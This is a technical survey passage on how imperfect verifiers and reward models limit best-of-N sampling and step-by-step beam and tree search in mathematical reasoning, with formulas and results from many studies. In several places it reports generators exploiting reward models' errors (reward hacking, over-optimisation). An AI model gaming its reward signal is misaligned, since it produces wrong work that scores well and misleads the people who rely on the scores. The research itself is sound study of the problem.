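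To see whether training teaches a judge more than such cues, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on human verdicts. They tested it on proofs from three 2025 competitions, where correct proofs were scarce. Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 54.0%. They then tested it on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. Training barely changed the share of accepted solutions with the right answer, from 60.4% to 62.6%, but it cut the share of right answers that the model accepted from 67.4% to 17.2%. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a right answer can have flawed working. The researchers suspect that the model mostly learned to be stricter and to notice missing justifications, and did not get better at the mathematics.

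They also used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs by a weaker model on two very hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were seriously flawed, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Its verdicts were right 85% of the time, yet every proof it approved was wrong. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote of five verdicts fixed this.

### Splitting the judge's work into smaller questions

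Two projects from 2026 try to make judging easier by asking narrower questions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates finding an error from confirming it, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. One stage reads the proof as a whole, then in smaller and smaller pieces, and lists all possible errors. A second stage takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The score for rejecting a proof is the highest probability of being serious assigned to any suspected error.

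Judging a specific suspected error seems to be easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120B on research-level problems and measured how well the scores separated good from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for specific suspected errors.

The study's priority was to keep correct proofs, which are rare on hard problems. On problems from the Putnam competition, each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. Within that limit, repeated voting rejected 38.4% of the wrong ones, and extra votes eventually stopped helping. The two-stage method rejected 70.4%, or 89.6% after its second stage was trained. If 1% of proofs are correct, an expert checking everything that passes the filter would read about 65 proofs for each correct one with voting, 32 with the two-stage method and 12 with the trained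 version. These figures depend on a rejection threshold chosen using proofs already known to be right or wrong. A user with a new kind of problem would have to estimate that threshold.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof before judging it. A language model divides the proof into blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The judge then checks one block at a time, assuming that any results the block cites are correct. A last step decides which reported errors matter. The layout resembles a formal proof, but a language model does the checking, so passing doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct. The rewriting can also change the argument, so an optional step compares the new version with the original.

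For example, in a flawed proof for a 2024 Olympiad problem, an early block shows that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The judge found the error when it was shown these two statements together without the rest of the proof.

On Hard2Verify, the block method and an ordinary judge built on the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, each found about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs, but the block method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 specific errors that their authors had later corrected. After eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors, though the block method missed fewer.

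Their most demanding test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A verifier had to locate each error and explain it. With GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of the errors in one run and the ordinary judge found 54%, with about the same share of false alarms. Because the test had only 24 errors, that gap is about three errors. Further runs raised the block method to 71% and hardly helped the ordinary judge.

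## Why choosing the highest score can favour wrong solutions

When correct candidates are rare, most of the candidates a verifier accepts can be wrong, even if its verdicts are usually right. This limits how much a system can gain by drawing more candidates, and on hard or unfamiliar problems the gain can be very small.

### The ceiling for a yes/no verifier

Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then a fraction pt of all candidates are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

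pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This share is Iyengar's ceiling for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Drawing more candidates can't raise it, because the proportion of correct to wrong candidates among those accepted stays the same.

Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Accepted correct candidates and accepted wrong candidates then each make up 9% of the total, so half of the accepted candidates are correct. On unfamiliar problems the generator and the verifier may both do worse. If only 2% of candidates are correct, and the verifier still accepts 90% of those but now accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the two shares become 1.8% and 29.4%, and only about 6% of the accepted candidates are correct. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. That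 ratio is nine in the first case, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, but only three in the second, where the odds start at 1 to 49.

If the verifier accepts a share s of all candidates, the chance that it accepts at least one of N candidates is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. The system's chance of success is this probability times the ceiling. The table compares this with a perfect verifier, whose success rate equals coverage.

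| Candidates | Familiar, perfect verifier | Familiar, f = 0.1 | Unfamiliar, perfect verifier | Unfamiliar, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% | 8% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% | 28% | 5.8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% | 73% | 5.8% |

False acceptances matter much less in small samples. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates (N) times the false acceptance rate (f). If a verifier accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most one percentage point with ten candidates.

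Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used the unit tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running them through much larger test suites. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off the decimals, so that 2.5 became 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

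The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In many cases, a weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the weak model couldn't catch up even with unlimited attempts. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this effect. This ceiling on accuracy applies to any check that passes some wrong answers, whether it uses unit tests or a learned verifier. A proof checker avoids the ceiling because it passes no wrong answers.

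An accepted solution is also less likely to be correct if many others were rejected before it, because repeated rejections suggest that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% when the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 42% when it comes on the third.

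If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of four Llama and Code Llama models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

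### When the verifier gives a score

When a verifier gives scores, the system can raise the ceiling by requiring a higher score, but only under one condition. A stricter threshold lowers both t, the share of correct solutions accepted, and f, the share of wrong solutions accepted, and the ceiling rises if f falls proportionally more. The ROC curve plots t against f for every threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this curve and the generator's coverage together determine how far a selection method falls short of the best possible one.

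Best-of-N becomes stricter as N grows because the winning score rises, even though there is no fixed threshold. Being stricter helps only if candidates with very high scores are more likely to be correct than those with fairly high scores.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that larger pools make the winning score more misleading. In their model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its quality is higher than that of every wrong one by Δ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise and the wrong ones get n − 1 between them, so the best-scoring wrong candidate is the one with the luckiest draw. On average, its luck adds about

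σ√(2 log(n − 1))

to its score, where log is the natural logarithm. The correct candidate stays ahead on average as long as this bonus is smaller than Δ, which gives a largest useful pool of

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8.4 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest reduction in the verifier's noise can therefore allow a much larger search.

These limits are too pessimistic. The square-root formula is meant for large pools and overstates the bonus in small ones. With seven wrong candidates, the bonus averages 1.35σ, but the formula gives 1.97σ. Exact averages raise the limit for Δ = 2σ from 8 candidates to about 28. Selection is also still useful at the formula's limit of eight candidates. With Δ = 2σ, the correct candidate has the highest score about 71% of the time, compared with a 12.5% chance of finding it with a random pick.

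A bigger problem is that the model includes only one correct candidate, however large the pool. A generator that is right a fifth of the time would put about 20 correct candidates in a pool of 100, each with its own random scoring error. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is pessimistic and treat their limit as a lower bound on how wide a search can safely be.

They tested the theory with beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, the search keeps k partial solutions and generates k next steps for each, so it chooses among k² candidates. One version kept the candidates with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The other scored candidates with the Math-Shepherd PRM.

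| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Candidates often had nearly the same perplexity. When Mistral answered biology questions, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, and in one of these a wrong answer beat the right one by 0.009.

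The results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the useful width for each kind of score from the accuracy figures that the theory was meant to explain. The experiments also stopped at width 4, where a single run on one subject took about a week on one processor. PRM guidance was still helping at that width, so the predicted decline for PRMs remains untested. (Other researchers have measured such declines in wider searches.)

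### Why the highest scores matter most

Suppose instead that 20% of candidates are correct, no matter how many the generator writes. Correct candidates' scores are normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong candidates' scores have the same distribution, except that they average 0. The higher a candidate's score, the more likely it is to be correct.

Now suppose the scores of wrong candidates have the same average but are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows what share of the candidates scoring above each threshold are correct, and how rare such scores are.

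| Score above | Correct, equal spread | How rare | Correct, wider spread for wrong candidates | How rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1 in 4 | 33% | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 64% | 1 in 20 | 30% | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 81% | 1 in 180 | 20% | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 91% | 1 in 3,400 | 8% | 1 in 300 |

With the wider spread, a score of 3 is two standard deviations above each group's average. The same fraction of each group scores above 3, so 20% of the candidates above that score are correct, the same as for a random pick. Candidates scoring above 4 are less likely to be correct than a random pick. A candidate is most likely to be correct at a score of only 1.8, where the chance is 36%.

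This changes what happens when the system draws more candidates. The next table gives the approximate chance that best-of-N returns a correct one.

| Candidates | Equal spread | Wider spread for wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 47% | 31% |
| 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 6% |

A verifier can give correct solutions higher scores on average and still make the system worse with every extra batch of candidates, if the scores of wrong solutions are spread widely enough. The highest-scoring candidate in a small sample usually comes from the group with the higher average, but in a large sample it comes from the group whose upper tail (its range of highest scores) extends further.

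Unfamiliar mistakes could cause this kind of spread. A verifier trained on arithmetic has seen many solutions that drop a factor of two, and it can learn to give them all low scores. Solutions with a kind of mistake that was missing from its training data may get almost any score, and best-of-N will pick the few that score very high. But unfamiliar correct solutions can get erratic scores too. If their scores spread out at least as much as those of wrong solutions, very high scores will still favour correct solutions, so distribution shift doesn't necessarily cause a reversal.

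Common measures of verifier quality can fail to reveal this problem. *UniScale* (2026) reports that, across 105,840 samples, a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one about 81% of the time. It describes the scores of wrong answers as randomly scattered, with no systematic tendency to be high, and takes this as support for using the scores to select answers. But scattered scores make best-of-N less accurate in large samples. In the example above, a correct candidate outscores a wrong one 76% of the time with equal spreads and 71% with unequal ones. With 1,000 candidates, however, the verifier with equal spreads is right 86% of the time and the one with unequal spreads only 6%.

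### Tail competition in real reward models

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, developed a general theory of this effect. Accuracy improves from one candidate to two if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very large N, the result depends only on the upper tails, which gives four patterns:

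| More often ahead in random pairs | Ahead in the upper tail | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls |

If the scores are normal, the group with the larger standard deviation wins in the upper tail, whatever the averages. When correct candidates have the higher average and wrong ones the wider spread, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

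n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the letters c and w stand for correct and wrong. For the example above this gives about 7 candidates, close to where its accuracy peaks. The formula looks much like the one from Dalal and colleagues, but it has the difference between two spreads where theirs has the noise itself. If the spreads are equal, there is no limit.

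Even when correct candidates predominate among the highest scores, the failure rate falls slowly as the number of candidates, N, grows. A perfect selector would make it fall exponentially with N, but Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores it falls only about as fast as a power of N.

They then tested six reward models on the solutions that Brown and colleagues had released. They report averages and variances for three settings, giving 18 combinations of model and setting. Correct solutions had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong solutions had the larger variance in 16. Across individual problems, correct solutions had the higher average and wrong ones the wider spread in 71% of cases.

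This suggests that reversals could be common, but variance is only a rough guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong solutions had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. Very low scores increase the variance, but they don't cause a wrong solution to be chosen.

In practice, more sampling still helped on average. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192. Yano and colleagues classed a problem as a case of reward hacking if accuracy on it eventually declined, and on those problems accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. A benchmark average can therefore rise while the system gets worse on some problems. Yano and colleagues use their formula to decide when to stop sampling. This is one of several cautious selection rules that researchers have proposed.

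### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from OpenAI, contains the best-known measurements of such a rise and fall. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to provide the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then selected answers to general instructions by the proxy's score and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

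For best-of-N, the average gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the curve starts from zero at N = 1. The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the generator's usual output. It grows slowly, from 1.2 with 10 candidates to 2.4 with 1,000 and 3.2 with 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. β was smaller for larger proxies, so over-optimisation did less damage.

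They also worked out why random noise alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. When the system selects a higher score, the fraction of the increase that reflects true quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is real. The verifier exaggerates the improvement, but true quality keeps rising. The researchers think the decline came mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

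This experiment measures how far a small model departs from a larger one, which may have its own faults. It also uses general instructions, which usually have no single right answer, so its curve can't be applied directly to mathematics.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) expresses the effect of noise as the correlation ρ between scores and true quality. If the two are jointly normal, best-of-N achieves ρ times the improvement in quality that a perfect verifier would. Sampling more candidates can make up the shortfall, but a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 570 candidates to match a perfect verifier that chooses among 10.

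Real verifiers can do worse than this model predicts. Reddy M and Karmakar set a task of finding a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as doubling or squaring a number. Their deliberately crude learned verifier predicted a program's quality from its length and from counts of its operations and adjacent pairs of operations. When the system selected programs by running them, the average share of test cases passed rose from 8% with one candidate to 83% with 2,048. When it selected by the learned score, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and was only 10% at 2,048. But in a second experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off and didn't fall, so even a crude verifier does not always cause a decline at the sample sizes people use.

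More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached at any N. The peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range, √(log M) increases by only about 40%. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost equally well, so the exact form of the curve is uncertain.

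Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when true quality is normally distributed, the improvement from selection is at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is d² (with d as above), so it grows with log N, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Drawing more candidates can help while N is small and K sets the limit, but once N is large, the training data set the limit and only more comparisons can raise it.

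## Where step-by-step search breaks down

A step-by-step search uses the verifier's scores after every step and permanently discards low-scoring partial solutions, whereas best-of-N uses the scores only once, after every candidate is finished. In beam search, the most common method, a PRM or an OVM scores K partial solutions at each step. The search keeps the b highest-scoring ones, and the generator writes K/b next steps for each. Once the solutions reach an answer or a length limit, the system picks the highest-scoring one or takes a vote weighted by the scores.

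If b is 1, the search is called greedy, because it follows only the best-scoring step each time. If b equals K, the search never deletes anything and becomes best-of-N.

Suppose a search with K = 4 and b = 2 starts on the cookie problem. The scores are invented.

| First step | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dozen is 48 cookies | 0.71 | Kept |
| 4 × 12 = 48 cookies | 0.69 | Kept |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.66 | Deleted |
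| Let x be each person's share | 0.52 | Deleted |

Both steps that the search kept overlook the "two" in "two dozen". Every finished solution will now give 3, unless the generator notices and corrects the 48. With best-of-N, the generator would have finished the two sound openings as well, and the verifier could still have chosen one of them at the end.

### Small risks add up

Suppose a search has a 95% chance at each step of keeping at least one partial solution that can still reach the right answer. About 60% of searches still have one after 10 steps (0.95¹⁰), and 36% do after 20. If the chance were 99% at each step, 82% of searches would still have one after 20 steps.

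Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, calculate how verifier noise causes these losses. In their model, a PRM's score is the true value of a partial solution plus a limited bias and some normally distributed noise. Suppose V of the partial solutions can still reach the right answer and W can't. A greedy search goes wrong if all V good ones score below some cutoff and at least one of the W bad ones scores above it. The chance of losing the right answer at that step is therefore at least

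Φ(a)ⱽ × [1 − Φ(a + δ)ᵂ]

Φ(a) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than its mean plus a times its standard deviation. δ is the largest amount by which a good partial solution's score exceeds a bad one's before noise is added, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The number a sets the cutoff. The formula holds for any a, so the most informative choice is the one that gives the highest result.

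For example, if a greedy search chooses among two good partial solutions and six bad ones at each step, and the good ones' scores lead by two standard deviations, it loses the right answer at least 3.5% of the time at each step. At most 49% of searches can then still reach the right answer after 20 steps. If the noise doubles, the lead shrinks to one standard deviation, the loss at each step rises to at least 17%, and at most 2% of searches can still reach it after 20 steps.

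A wider beam helps, because a search that keeps two partial solutions fails only when at least two bad ones outscore every good one. In the noisier example, this lowers the minimum chance of failure at each step from 17% to just under 7%, and raises the upper limit on the chance of surviving 20 steps to about 25%. But the calculation assumes the noise in each score is independent. A verifier that overrates "4 dozen is 48 cookies" will probably overrate "4 × 12 = 48 cookies" too, so keeping a second partial solution may help less than the calculation suggests. Joo and Klabjan recognise that similar partial solutions can share errors, and treat that problem separately.

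Generating more candidates for the next step makes a good one more likely to appear, but it also gives bad steps more chances to receive a very high score. Dalal and colleagues describe the same problem with the highest score in a large pool, but in step-by-step search it can happen at every step.

Early steps are especially risky because the final answer is still far away. In *PRM-BAS* (2025), a PRM for problems that include images had its highest training error on early steps, so the search starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the solutions get longer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) instead lets the generator occasionally erase some of what it has written and try again. It proves that this backtracking can limit the build-up of errors under one mathematical model of an imperfect verifier.

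### Larger searches can find fewer answers

Yu and colleagues measured how these losses affect coverage. They tested two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH, comparing beam search guided by OVMs or PRMs with plain sampling, in which the generator writes each complete solution independently. In every combination, search did better with few samples but eventually fell behind as the number of samples grew.

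The table shows the difference in coverage on Level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH, when an OVM guided the search. A positive number means the search solved more problems. The training data for the second row contained no Level 5 problems.

| Level 5 problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level included in training | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level held out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

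Most of the loss occurred even when the training data included Level 5. Leaving it out made the result 5.8 points worse with one solution and 8.9 points worse with 32. PRM-guided search also did worse than plain sampling, but the extra loss on held-out levels was much smaller than for OVMs.

The comparison matches the number of finished solutions but not the amount of computation. The search drew eight possible next steps for every partial solution it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as plain sampling. Some of its early lead may come from this extra computation. With 32 solutions, the search covered far fewer problems than plain sampling despite the extra computation.

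Yu and colleagues then looked at why the OVM searches failed. In 77% to 89% of failures, the generator had written a step that could lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low and the search discarded it. In the rest, the generator had written no such step. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), attributes such failures to value models being unreliable on unseen reasoning paths, and proposes models that also estimate their own uncertainty.

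These losses in coverage may matter less to a user, who has to choose one of the 32 solutions without knowing which is right. Plain sampling increases coverage by producing varied solutions, while solutions from a beam search often share their first steps. But a search with lower coverage could still return more right answers if a larger share of its finished solutions were correct. In Yu, Gao and Wang's earlier tests on GSM8K, for example, the answers chosen after OVM-guided search were at least as accurate as those from best-of-N.

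The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has since published the study as Yu, Li and Wang (2026), *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The original title referred to verifier-guided search in general rather than beam search. The figures above come from the 2025 version.

### Tree search against best-of-N

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared methods by the accuracy of the answer they return. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the Qwen PRM of the same size, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Besides beam search, they tried two methods that can return to an earlier point in the tree of partial solutions:

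- Greedy best-first search always continues the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree.
- Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) picks a promising partial solution, adds a step and lets the generator finish from there. It then uses the PRM's score for the finished solution to update its estimates for all the earlier steps on that path.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% |
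| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.8–71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 options per step | 71.6% |
| Majority voting among 8 | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 options per step | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0–48.1% |

None of the searches beat best-of-N, although they generated considerably more text. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-N, so their main drawback was wasted computation. Greedy search was significantly worse, and giving it 20 options per step instead of 6 did not help.

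Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps drawing possible next steps until the expected improvement in the PRM's score is too small to justify another draw. This should have worked well if the PRM ranked steps correctly. It reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on the penalty set for each draw, both significantly below best-of-N. Coverage with eight plain attempts was 79.8%, so the generator was writing correct solutions that the PRM did not rank first.

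The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues describe this as reliability degrading with "reasoning depth", although they measured distance from the final answer. Even a perfect forecaster's scores would correlate less with the result early on, because the generator can still go right or wrong. The lower correlation therefore does not prove that the PRM judges early steps badly. However, a search that relies on scores of partial solutions has to act on this weaker information, while best-of-N can wait until the solutions are finished. MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions and had the best average ranking of the searches.

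The correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's training covered, than on other test sets. That gap lasted until about 30 steps before the end, beyond which the correlations were low on all the test sets.

The study tested only one generator and one PRM. That PRM scores steps for correctness, and a model that estimates the chance of success might have guided the search better.

Wide beams can fail even without a learned verifier. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search with eight open models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The search used no verifier and kept the partial solutions to which the generator assigned the highest probability. Wider beams left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than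 two.

### Search helps most on fairly hard problems

Search does help under some conditions. The best-known evidence comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested Google's PaLM 2, now several generations old, on 500 MATH problems. They first used a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes. They suspect the cause was that GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset and PaLM 2's looked different, so they switched to a PRM trained on PaLM 2's own rollouts.

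With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 samples, its lead shrank and it often fell behind. Some searches had produced high-scoring solutions that didn't solve the problem. These solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, or were only one or two steps long.

Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, in which the generator writes up to k further steps before the PRM scores the current one. The extra steps should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Each sample takes k + 1 times as much compute, so looking three steps ahead leaves a quarter as many samples.

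They then divided the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts:

- On the two easiest groups, larger budgets made beam search less accurate, but did not have this effect on best-of-N.
- On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

Their explanation is that on easy problems the generator already writes many correct solutions and the verifier mostly judges them correctly, so searching for higher scores mainly finds solutions the verifier overrates. On harder problems, the generator rarely writes a correct solution unaided, and guiding it at intermediate steps can make correct solutions more common.

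This seems to conflict with the large losses Yu and colleagues found on the hardest MATH problems. Much of the difference probably comes from the studies' different measures. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is correct, but best-of-N or a weighted vote will often miss a single correct solution. A search that makes correct solutions more common on some problems and loses them completely on others could therefore lower coverage while raising accuracy. The two studies also used different generators and verifiers, so this explanation is untested.

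Choosing the search method and its settings separately for each level of difficulty gave better results, and 16 samples came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. Users don't have an answer key to sort problems by difficulty, so Snell and colleagues also estimated difficulty from the PRM's average score, which worked nearly as well at small budgets. But both the answer-key and PRM estimates used 2,048 samples per problem, and the comparison doesn't count that compute. A system would get the fourfold saving only if it could estimate difficulty with much less compute.

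### Why DeepSeek gave up on both methods

DeepSeek tried PRMs and tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and used neither in the final training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
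- A generator trained against a learned PRM will find ways to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

Their attempt followed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. They used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to find answers, trained both the generator and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. A language model has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so they limited how far the search could expand each point, which meant it could get stuck in poor solutions. The value model guided every step of the search, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for the generator to keep improving.

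These are mostly objections to using PRMs and search in training. Guo and colleagues write that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and can help guide a search, and that MCTS can improve answers when it has a trained value model. They also say that their own failures with these methods don't rule out using them to produce good reasoning models.

DeepSeek instead trained the generator by reinforcement learning, mostly with rule-based checks of the final answer for mathematics. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches within a single long solution. It can therefore abandon a bad path without an outside verifier, so an early mistake does less harm than in the cookie example. On AIME 2024, its accuracy was 79.8% with a single attempt and 86.7% with majority voting, while its coverage with 64 attempts was 90.0%. Voting thus recovered about two thirds of the available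 improvement, which left little for a learned verifier to add on that exam.

Later in 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers with DeepSeekMath-V2, but those judge complete proofs and do not prune a search.

### Fewer and better-informed checks

Reasoning models write very long solutions, so a search that scores every line makes many decisions. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that on long solutions, beam search guided by a process reward model (PRM) did not consistently beat methods that use no PRM.

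In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got better results by scoring much larger pieces. The generator writes blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the search scores the partial solution only at the end of each block, so a 16,000-token solution has just four blocks. If each decision had a 95% chance of keeping a good path, about 81% of searches would still have one after four decisions.

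Working in blocks also avoids having to define a step. To train their value model, Wang, Zhou and colleagues took solutions that four DeepSeek models had generated for about 45,000 problems, cut them off at random points, and had the smallest of the four models finish them. A program labeled each result as correct, incorrect or too long to finish. They used the resulting 2.5 million examples to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the chance of reaching a correct answer from any point in a solution.

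The search generates two possible blocks after each partial solution and keeps the better half of all the results. With larger budgets, it runs several smaller searches in parallel to keep the solutions varied. The final answer is chosen by a vote weighted by the value model's scores, which worked much better than picking the highest-scoring solution.

The table gives average accuracy on 120 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a budget of 256 solutions. A plain majority vote scored 39.7%.

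| Source of the scores | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| A model trained on the same data to compare solutions | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Their method gained 6 points over plain voting. Search contributed only 2.5 of those points, or about three problems, and the weighted vote contributed the rest. With either of the existing PRMs, search added just 0.4 points, so the choice of verifier mattered more than the search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that search guided by a PRM finds more right answers with fewer tokens when the PRM has more training data.

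With the same value model, search's advantage over plain majority voting fell from 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter generator to 1.4 points with a stronger 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the larger generator scored lower with search (59.6%) than with voting (67.0%). One possible reason is that the value model learned how often the smallest DeepSeek model succeeds from a given point, which may be less informative about a generator that can recover from more mistakes.

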